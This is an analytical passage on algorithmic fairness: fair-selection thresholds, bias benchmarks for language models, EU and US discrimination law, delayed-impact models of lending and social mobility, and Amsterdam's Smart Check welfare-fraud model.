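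A model trained without any correction selected women at 71.4% of the men's rate. The method raised this to 77.6% at most. Separate thresholds for men and women reached 78.3% with the same accuracy, and close to 100% if the university accepted a further loss in accuracy of less than 1%. The bias in these records was artificial, so the exact figures matter less than the proof that goes with them. Suppose a blind rule and a rule with separate thresholds select the same number of people from each group. The thresholds pick the people in each group with the best chances, so

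gain in accuracy = 2 × s × (p_T − p_B) ≥ 0

Here s is the share of all applicants only the thresholds select, p_T is their average chance of success, and p_B is the average chance of success among those only the blind rule selects. The gain is zero only if the two rules select the same people.

The course example shows how large the gain can be. With separate thresholds, the college can admit 175 people from each group and expect 265 of the 350 to finish. If it can see only the test band, it can achieve parity only by admitting equal shares of the high band, where A is overrepresented, and the low band, where B is. The best such rule admits all 300 middle scorers, plus 25 of the 350 high scorers and 25 of the 350 low scorers, chosen by lottery. Only 205 of those admitted would finish. The college would also turn away about 93 of B's 100 high scorers, all of whom it would admit if it ignored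 parity.

A richer set of features would reduce this loss, but only by revealing group membership. If an applicant's school and postcode together reveal her group exactly, a model that isn't given her group can still work it out and do anything that a model with direct access could do. Lipton and colleagues point out that developers then have a reason to collect features that predict group membership and nothing else. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* warns that such methods may worsen the injustice they are meant to reduce because of the incentives they create. On the computer science course, for example, a woman with interests typical of male applicants would be more likely to lose her place, which is a poor way to encourage women to enter male-dominated fields.

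These results count against requiring both equal selection rates and blindness to group membership. They do not refute strict formal equality, because its supporters do not seek equal rates. If the college has a good reason to equalise the rates, it does less harm by considering group membership openly. It can then rank applicants within each group by their prospects, and applicants can see what they lose under the policy.

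### When language models should treat groups differently

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) found in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that 32 of 37 earlier sets of questions testing language models for bias counted any difference between groups as a fault. A model could get a perfect score on such a test by never distinguishing between groups, even where it should. For example, an American clothing shop that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. A model that treats the two alike gives the shop bad legal advice.

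Wang and colleagues wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of each set the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. Four sets concern facts, such as which religious groups could more reasonably seek asylum from a given country. The other four concern values, such as which of two insults is more harmful. The researchers used two scores:

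difference awareness = A / (A + B + C)

contextual awareness = A / (A + D + E)

For the 1,000 questions where a distinction is right, A is the number of times the model picks the correct group, B the number of times it picks the wrong group, and C the number of times it treats the groups alike. D and E count the times it picks either group when it should treat them alike. A model that picks the correct group whenever a distinction is right, but also picks a group in every other question, scores 1 for difference awareness and only 0.5 for contextual awareness.

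The researchers tested ten models in late 2024. On two popular older tests, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o scored highest for fairness, between 0.95 and 1. On the new questions, they seldom scored above 0.75. More capable models had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness.

Wang and colleagues then added four standard instructions to be unbiased, and difference awareness fell in nearly every case. Some models stopped giving correct answers. For example, a model that had said women were overrepresented in an occupation would say that neither sex was after being told to be fair. When instructed to pay more attention to differences, models made distinctions where they should not have. Newer models may do better, but a single instruction is unlikely to be enough for a model to judge when a distinction is appropriate.

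The results on facts are more convincing than those on values, because a false statement about who works in an occupation is an error under any doctrine of equality of opportunity. One set of value questions is about whether more effort should be made to recruit members of a particular group into an occupation where they are underrepresented. Wang and colleagues count yes as correct, but a strict supporter of formal equality would say no, and a model that agreed with her would get a low score. The researchers accept that people may reject the values in these questions, and advise users to choose the sets that suit their purpose.

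### European law

In the Test-Achats case, the EU's Court of Justice stopped insurers from pricing by sex, a sensitive feature that improves their predictions. Women tend to live longer than men, and young women have fewer car accidents than young men, so insurers used to charge the sexes different prices. A 2004 European directive required equal premiums but let countries keep the difference where accurate statistics supported it. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer association, challenged this exception, and the court struck it down in 2011. Since 21 December 2012, insurers have not been allowed to use sex to set an individual's premiums or benefits on new contracts.

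This is close to strict formal equality, which rules out sex even as evidence of something relevant. But the court held only that an exception with no end date contradicted the directive's own aim of equal premiums. Insurers may still base premiums on age, which nobody chooses either, so the ruling is much less demanding than luck egalitarianism.

Under the European Commission's guidelines on the ruling, insurers may still collect customers' sex and use it to estimate the total risk they carry, as long as no individual customer's price depends on it. They may also use features that correlate with sex if these are risk factors in their own right. Motor insurers may consider a car's engine size, even though men tend to drive more powerful cars, but not a driver's height or weight, which would only stand in for sex. Lipton and colleagues' hair-length model would fail this test for the same reason.

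European data protection law generally bans the processing of especially sensitive data, including race, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. A developer who obeys the ban can't easily check whether a hiring model works worse for one ethnic group. The EU's AI Act of 2024 therefore made an exception for developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, admissions and lending. They may process such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first show that other data, including artificial data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access, keep the data from other organisations, and delete them once they have corrected the bias. The Commission later proposed extending the exception to organisations that use these systems and to AI systems outside the high-risk category, and its proposal led to the Act's amendment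 in 2026.

The exception suits formal-plus best, because correcting a test that underestimates a group requires the data to discover the error. But "bias" could mean unequal error rates, unequal selection rates or something else, and the choice depends on one's doctrine. The exception also doesn't permit anyone to use ethnicity as an input to a decision. A luck egalitarian college that wanted to rank applicants within ethnic groups would still have to justify that under discrimination law.

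### Race in American admissions

In 2023 the US Supreme Court ruled against the admissions policies of Harvard and the University of North Carolina, which both considered applicants' race. If A and B are racial groups and the college is American, it can no longer use Roemer's method with race as a circumstance, or add points for race as formal-plus might recommend.

The ruling comes closest to strict formal equality but departs from it in two ways. It left in place the preference that many universities give to the children of former students, which violates formal equality. It also lets applicants write about how race has affected their lives, and universities may give them credit for, say, the courage with which they faced discrimination. The court required that an applicant be "treated based on his or her experiences as an individual". This is closer to luck egalitarians' interest in what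 people did with their circumstances, although universities must judge each applicant individually, whereas Roemer compares whole types.

The ruling gives less guidance on training and auditing. Wang and colleagues see it as part of a legal trend against distinguishing between groups, but note that it does not necessarily prohibit algorithms that do so. A dispute over a selective public school in Virginia had raised part of this question. The school reserved places for the best pupils at each local middle school, and parents complained that officials had designed the policy to admit fewer Asian Americans. An appeals court upheld the policy, and in 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which left the policy in place without settling the principle. The college could similarly use parents' education to choose among applicants, but its legal position would be weaker if it had picked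 that feature only because it correlates with race.

### Disparate impact

American law also restricts practices that have a "disparate impact", meaning that they are neutral on their face but disadvantage a protected group without sufficient justification. The Supreme Court recognised such claims in 1971, in a case about a power company that required a diploma and certain test scores for jobs. The requirements excluded many more Black applicants than white ones, and the company couldn't show that they were related to the work.

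In April 2025 President Trump issued an executive order called "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy". As the law firm Orrick explains in *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act* (2026), it directs federal agencies to eliminate liability for disparate impact as far as possible, on the ground that equal treatment guarantees equal opportunity and not equal outcomes. Several agencies have acted on it:

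| Field | Change | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programmes with federal funding | The Justice Department removed its disparate-impact rules in December 2025 | Final |
| Housing | The housing department, HUD, proposed in January 2026 to remove its rules | Courts still recognise these claims |
| Credit | The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed its "effects test" in April 2026 | In force since 21 July 2026 |

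The National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) describes the change for federally funded programmes. In housing, HUD (2026) proposes to leave the question to the courts. In *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026), the law firm Nixon Peabody advises landlords to keep checking the effects of their policies because of existing precedents. An act of Congress establishes disparate impact liability in employment, so an executive order can stop agencies from pursuing such claims but can't stop workers from suing.

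The credit rule matters most for predictive models. It removes the effects test, which dated from 1977 according to the National Consumer Law Center, an opponent of the change. Lenders may now use neutral criteria whatever their effect on different groups, unless, as Cullen and Dykman explain, the criteria act as proxies for protected characteristics. The bureau also restricted special loan programmes for groups that have had little access to credit, and Steptoe describes new limits on targeting these programmes by race, sex or religion. Husch Blackwell (2026) reports that the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them hostile, and adopted the rule as proposed. Greenberg Traurig notes in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) that it is uncertain whether courts will accept the bureau's reading of the law.

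The order's title refers to equality of opportunity, and its content matches the strict formal version. Rawls and the luck egalitarians also reject equal outcomes as the goal, but their versions of equal opportunity are much more demanding. The order's contrast between opportunity and outcomes is therefore a poor reason to prefer its version to theirs.

Disparate-impact law also does not require equal outcomes, since an employer can defend a gap by showing that the practice serves the needs of the job. The power company lost because its requirements were irrelevant to the work, which violated formal equality's rule that selectors should use relevant qualifications. Abolishing disparate-impact claims therefore makes part of formal equality harder to enforce. Defenders of the order can reply that employers who fear lawsuits may quietly adopt quotas, which formal equality also forbids. That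 worry is reasonable, but it is a better reason to clarify the standard of justification than to end the claims.

The exception for proxies is also hard to apply in practice, because a lender can't tell whether a postcode is acting as a proxy for race without data on borrowers' race. American credit rules generally stop lenders from asking for this data outside mortgages and a few other cases, so auditors often have to estimate race from surnames and addresses. European developers can get the real data for an audit if they meet the AI Act's conditions. Such access makes a rule against proxies much easier to enforce.

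### Colorado's change of course

In 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a comprehensive law on AI. The law required companies to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", which covered unlawful effects as well as unlawful treatment. It also protected companies that used a system to test themselves for discrimination or to redress past discrimination by widening a pool of applicants.

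The act never took effect. A federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). On 14 May the governor signed a replacement that dropped the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, 2026, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*). Two months later, a federal proposal against state AI laws still singled out the repealed ban (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

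The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 in fields including education, jobs, housing and credit. Davis Wright Tremaine warns in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it. The state published draft rules in October 2026. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), Crenshaw asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least another twelve months before companies have to comply.

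Suppose the college is in Colorado and uses a model to choose its students. It must tell applicants about the model and explain the model's role in plain language within 30 days of rejecting someone. A rejected applicant can ask the college to correct wrong facts about her, but not to correct the score. She can also ask for a trained person with the power to overturn the decision to review it using the original evidence, as far as this is commercially reasonable. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these rights, but the applicant can still sue under the state's older discrimination laws, and using a model is no defence.

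These rights fit formal equality, because they help ensure that the college judges each applicant on accurate and relevant facts. They would do little for the 140 rejected applicants from B who would have finished. The college recorded their marks correctly, and a reviewer looking at any one of these applicants would see marks below the high band. The unequal admission rates appear only when someone compares the groups, which the new law doesn't require the college to do.

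## Following the effects beyond a single decision

Suppose an employer hires only people who have finished the college's course. Under the college's original rule, 200 members of A and 80 members of B finish. If the employer picks 140 of them by lottery, it hires about 100 from A and 40 from B, or half of each group's graduates. That satisfies statistical parity among graduates, but of the 500 people in each group who first applied to the college, about 20% of A and 8% of B get the job.

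The employer passes the test because the college, and partly the schools before it, already sorted the applicants. The job will then help the people who get it, and later their children, compete for other opportunities. A test of one decision misses both the earlier sorting and these later advantages. It can also miss harm to the people a correction was meant to help.

### Loans that lower the borrower's score

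In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), Liu, Dean and colleagues modelled a bank lending to two groups. A borrower who repays earns the bank interest and gets a better credit score, while one who defaults costs the bank money and gets a worse score. They judged each lending rule by the average change in the disadvantaged group's scores:

Δμ = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x)

Here π(x) is the share of the group with score x, τ(x) is the share of those people who get a loan, and Δ(x) is the expected change in score for a borrower who starts at x. People the bank refuses keep their old scores.

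Suppose the disadvantaged group has 500 members, divided like group B: 100 have an 80% chance of repaying, 150 have a 60% chance and 250 have a 20% chance. Repaying raises a borrower's score by 50 points, and defaulting lowers it by 50. The bank lends first to the members most likely to repay.

| Share of the group that gets a loan | Average change in the group's scores |
|---|---|
| 20% | +6 |
| 50% | +9 |
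| 60% | +6 |
| 80% | 0 |
| 90% | −3 |

If the bank earns $1,000 from a repaid loan and loses $3,000 on a default, it breaks even at a 75% chance of repayment. Without outside constraints, it lends to the top 20% of the group, and the group's average score rises by 6 points. Liu and colleagues proved that a profit-seeking bank never lowers a group's average score as long as the bank needs a higher chance of repayment to expect a profit than the borrower needs to expect a higher score.

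Statistical parity has no such guarantee. Suppose the other group is more than three times as large, and half of its members are good risks with an 80% chance of repaying. The bank then gives up less profit by lending to half of both groups than by cutting its loans to the larger one, and the disadvantaged group's average score rises by 9 points. But if the other group is more than eleven times as large, and 90% of its members are good risks, the bank lends to 90% of both groups. It can afford the defaults, but the disadvantaged group's average score falls by 3 points.

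Requiring equal true positive rates can also help or harm the disadvantaged group. Liu and colleagues describe conditions under which this requirement raises the group's scores while parity lowers them, because it leads to fewer loans than parity does. It can even lead to fewer loans than the bank would make without any such requirement. This happens when the group has only a few good risks but the bank can easily recognise them, so the group's true positive rate is already higher than the other group's.

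The case for both measures is stronger if the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's creditworthiness. The bank then lends the group too little to begin with, so a rule that pushes it to lend more is less likely to make it lend too much.

Liu and colleagues suggest trying to raise the group's scores directly, within a limit on the bank's lost profit. In the example, reaching the best rate of 50% would cost the bank $90,000. With a limit of $30,000, it could lend to 50 people from the middle band, and the average gain would be 7 points. This avoids copying a rate that suits another group, but it requires a good forecast of how loans affect borrowers. The average can also rise while some borrowers are harmed. At the best rate, 60 of the 150 extra borrowers would default.

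Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, used a similar model to ask whether the bank might gain too. Lending to an applicant with a 74% chance of repaying costs the bank an average of $40. If she repays, her chance rises to 85% and her next loan earns the bank an average of $400. If she defaults, the bank can refuse her next time. Lending to her is therefore profitable on average over two rounds. They proved that, when lending to people at the break-even point makes them better customers on average, a bank that gives fairness little or no weight could give it more weight and do at least as well on both profit and fairness. This result holds for maximin, which never lowers either group's lending rate. For equality, it needs further conditions, because equality can mean lending less to the better-off group.

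If the bank measures its success by accuracy instead of profit, its results can improve partly because its borrowers are worse off. Defaults can lower people's scores so much that refusing them loans becomes an easy, correct decision.

### Advantage across generations

A society that cares only about total success can still have a reason to favour disadvantaged applicants. In *Allocating Opportunities in a Dynamic Model of Intergenerational Mobility* (2021), Heidari and Kleinberg imagine a society that offers a place, such as a university education, to a share α of each generation. Ability, a, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both social classes. The chance of success is

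disadvantaged: σa

advantaged: σa + τ

where τ is the head start that comes from an advantaged background. A disadvantaged person who succeeds joins the advantaged class, and her child is born into it. An advantaged person's child is advantaged either way. The society adds up successes over all generations, giving each generation γ times the weight of the one before, with γ below 1.

Suppose an advantaged applicant with a 62% chance of success and a disadvantaged applicant with a 60% chance are competing for one remaining place. Choosing the disadvantaged applicant loses 0.02 expected successes now. But if she succeeds, her descendants start with an advantage. Suppose this advantage adds 0.075 successes per generation, and each generation counts half as much as the last. The expected future gain is then 0.6 × 0.075 × (½ + ¼ + …) = 0.045, which outweighs the loss.

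Heidari and Kleinberg found that the best policy often sets a lower threshold for the disadvantaged class. Sometimes this is temporary and ends once that class has shrunk to a certain size. In other cases it lasts for every generation, and the class shrinks towards nothing. It lasts even in a very impatient society if

ασ > τ

This condition means that the most able disadvantaged applicants would still beat the weakest successful applicants if nearly everyone else were advantaged. With places for 35% of people, σ = 0.8 and a head start of 0.2, the condition holds, since 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.28, which is more than 0.2. With σ = 0.6 and a head start of 0.4, it fails, and only a patient enough society would keep favouring the disadvantaged.

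The argument is useful against someone who thinks that favouring disadvantaged applicants must waste talent. It is a poor substitute for an egalitarian argument, because it gives the least support for favouring these applicants when others' head start over them is largest, which is when a luck egalitarian would want to do most for them. The model is also about class, and leaves out discrimination by race or sex.

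Gaps between groups can appear even when neither group starts with an advantage. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (Pokharel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) models two identical groups whose members are either "high" or "low" types. A college admits high types first and treats people of the same type alike in both groups. Attending makes a person more likely to be a high type in the next round. The admissions rule meets the equalised odds standard of fairness in every round.

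One group still gets ahead by chance from time to time. If each person has an even chance of being a high type, the share of high types will typically differ by about 3 percentage points between two groups of 500, and by about 10 between two groups of 50. These gaps close on average, but more slowly when the college makes more difference to people's prospects.

Pokharel and colleagues then gave the leading group a slight extra advantage, such as better contacts. With that advantage, an early lead that arose by luck can become permanent. A lasting gap therefore doesn't by itself prove that the groups started out different or that a selector discriminated. For the same reason, a college can't stop checking once it has reached parity.

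### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam tried to build a fair model, called Smart Check, for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. Under the old process, caseworkers flagged suspicious applications, and investigators could then demand bank statements or visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025) describes how the city designed Smart Check so that it could investigate fewer people and find more errors.

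The first version of the model learned from about 3,400 past investigations and used 15 features, such as assets and previous benefits, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. It left out sex, nationality and age, and avoided obvious proxies such as postcodes. The city ran it on past applications, where its results had no consequences for applicants.

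| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 35% | 53% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 14% | 18% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 26% | 44% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 40% | 33% |

The city chose to equalise the second row, which it called the false positive share, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. This share is easy to confuse with the false positive rate in the third row. The table implies that about 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the others needed no investigation. If the city had wrongly flagged 14% of each whole group, it would therefore have flagged about 26% of blameless Dutch applicants and 35% of blameless non-Dutch ones. The city's measure is fair to groups as wholes, but a blameless non-Dutch applicant could reasonably object to it.

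The model was initially almost twice as likely to wrongly flag non-Western applicants as Western ones. To narrow this gap, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had needed investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. Among cases that had not, it did the reverse. This weakened the link the model had learned between features common among non-Western applicants and the need for an investigation. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of the two groups.

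Other gaps grew. The reliability of flags varied more across nationalities, as we would expect from the conflict between fairness measures. Full-time parents were already more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting by nationality widened that gap. Still, the city wrote in *Researchworthiness*, the system's public entry in the Algorithm Register, that the model treated groups more equally than caseworkers did on almost every sensitive characteristic.

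In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model in a live pilot. The gaps reappeared in the opposite direction. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants. It also led to more investigations, though it was meant to reduce them, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications with errors. The city stopped the pilot that November, after spending an estimated €500,000 on the project and another €35,000 on consultants.

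Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess investigations to a threshold that was too low. More than half of the training cases were labelled as needing investigation, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. A higher threshold could have prevented the excess, but it might not have fixed the reversed gaps, which nobody has fully explained.

Chance may explain part of the reversal. Suppose the pilot covered 800 women and 800 men, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the women and 12.3% of the men. The relative difference is 22%, but a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in nine if the true rates were equal. Chance would be a less plausible explanation for the same relative difference if the model flagged people more often. Ferrara recommends calculating the smallest gap that an audit could detect in a group of a given size, so that an auditor knows when there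 is too little data to tell whether a gap is due to chance.

### Signs that an assumption has failed

Amsterdam checked its model carefully, but an auditor can see several warning signs only by comparing one stage with another. In the delayed-effect models, other signs appear only after a decision has changed people's lives.

| Sign | Assumption in doubt |
|---|---|
| The positive label is much more common in the training data than among new cases | The training data represent the people the model will judge |
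| Trained staff disagree about how to label the same case | The label measures the construct |
| A gap closes in old data but returns or reverses in live use | A correction that worked on past cases will work on new ones |
| Correcting a gap for one group widens it for another | The designers can deal with each sensitive feature separately |
| People do worse after being accepted than similar people who were refused | Acceptance is a benefit |
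| Accuracy rises while applicants' qualifications fall | What is good for the decision-maker is good for applicants |
| The gap in qualifications grows with each round of applicants | Earlier decisions have not affected who is qualified now |

Each of these signs is a reason to re-examine the assumption before adjusting the model again. None of them proves that a decision was unfair, since applicants' qualifications might fall for other reasons, such as a recession.

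The fifth sign is hard to detect because decision-makers rarely learn how the people they refused would have done. The college could fill a few places by lottery among applicants near its cut-off and follow both the winners and the losers. A lottery would be much harder to defend for deciding who gets bail or whose home fraud investigators visit.

### Green's case for substantive fairness

Some critics think that judging single decisions is the wrong method, even with good follow-up. Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, calls this method "formal algorithmic fairness" and argues that it leaves reformers with a bad choice between a model that only looks fair and no reform at all. In his view, the conflict between fairness measures seems unavoidable because researchers take unequal base rates as given and ask only how to make the decision.

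Green's alternative, substantive algorithmic fairness, aims to reduce both the inequalities that exist before a decision and the harm to people who get an unfavourable one. The college could help to improve B's schools, and let rejected applicants retake the test or transfer in after a year elsewhere. Amsterdam could make investigations less intrusive. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, suggested using an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. A mistake would then lead to an unnecessary letter rather than an unnecessary investigation.

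This is good advice about where to spend money and effort, but it only partly resolves the conflict. Equal base rates would remove it, but better schools take years to produce them. Making rejection less harmful makes the conflict matter less but doesn't remove it. The college still has to set a cut-off this year, with 1,000 applicants for 350 places.

Refusing to use a model doesn't avoid the decision either. Amnesty International wants a ban on governments' use of risk-profiling algorithms, and wants public bodies to stop using them at once (van Trigt, 2026). When Amsterdam dropped its Smart Check model, it went back to caseworkers, who were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, according to the city's own analysis. That may still have been the right choice, since the model was no better and had cost a lot of money, but the caseworkers' decisions need an audit as much as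 the model's did.

### Opening more routes past a bottleneck

In *Bottlenecks*, Fishkin objects to a society making many good things in life depend on passing through one narrow point, such as a degree or an entrance test. A bottleneck is more severe when more opportunities depend on it and there are fewer exceptions. He would help people through it and also open ways around it. A society with many routes to a good life has less need to work out exactly who deserves to pass through each one.

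A college that took this seriously would accept evidence besides its test. Suppose it offers the 300 middle scorers a free summer trial course. Of the 180 who would finish the full course, 150 pass the trial, and so do 30 of the 120 who would drop out. Those who pass have an 83% chance of finishing, compared with 80% for the high scorers. If the trial works equally well in both groups, the college can admit all 180 who pass and fill the other 170 places by lottery among the high scorers.

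| Rule | Places, A | Places, B | Expected finishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test only | 250 | 100 | 280 |
| Test and summer trial | about 211 | about 139 | 286 |

The second route narrows the gap in selection rates from 30 points to about 15 without using anyone's group membership, and slightly more students finish. These results depend on an accurate trial that people can afford to attend. If members of B can't attend because they have to work all summer, the trial becomes another bottleneck.

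Fishkin's proposal would also involve changes outside the college. Employers could stop requiring this particular course for jobs that don't need it, and lenders could assess applicants in different ways instead of all using the same credit score. But adding routes doesn't remove the need to select people. The college still needs some view of fairness to choose a pass mark for the trial and decide how many places to give to those who pass.

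### Standing instead of shares

Anderson bases her objections to luck egalitarianism on a relational view, in which equality means that nobody can dominate, exclude or look down on others. Domination, exclusion and contempt can all exist under an equal distribution, and some unequal distributions need not involve any of them. Green draws on this tradition when he asks reformers to look for social hierarchies, not only gaps.

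Amsterdam consulted its Participation Council, a committee of 15 that included welfare recipients and their advocates, about its experiment in scoring welfare applicants for fraud. The city dropped some features, including age, in response to the council's comments, but in March 2022 the council asked it to abandon the experiment. The council argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. No fairness measure, including equal shares of false positives, could have answered this objection, because the council's complaint was that the city treated people who needed money as suspects.

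A welfare office that accepted this view would start by examining its own powers. It might end unannounced home visits, stop treating mistakes on forms as wrongdoing, and let recipients vote on the system as well as comment on it. The college would conclude that equal error rates are not enough if it found that rejection marks members of B as inferior and that its graduates hold so many positions of authority that a shortage of graduates from B leaves the group without influence.

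Even a respectful office has to decide which applications to check. It could choose them by lottery, which singles nobody out. But if the council's figure is right, about 97 of every 100 people checked this way would have committed no fraud. When caseworkers chose whom to check, somewhat more than half of those checked had done nothing wrong. Selecting people by risk spares many innocent people an investigation, but it places suspicion on those who resemble past offenders. The relational view gives the office a reason to make each check as mild as possible, but the office must still choose between the lottery and the risk score.
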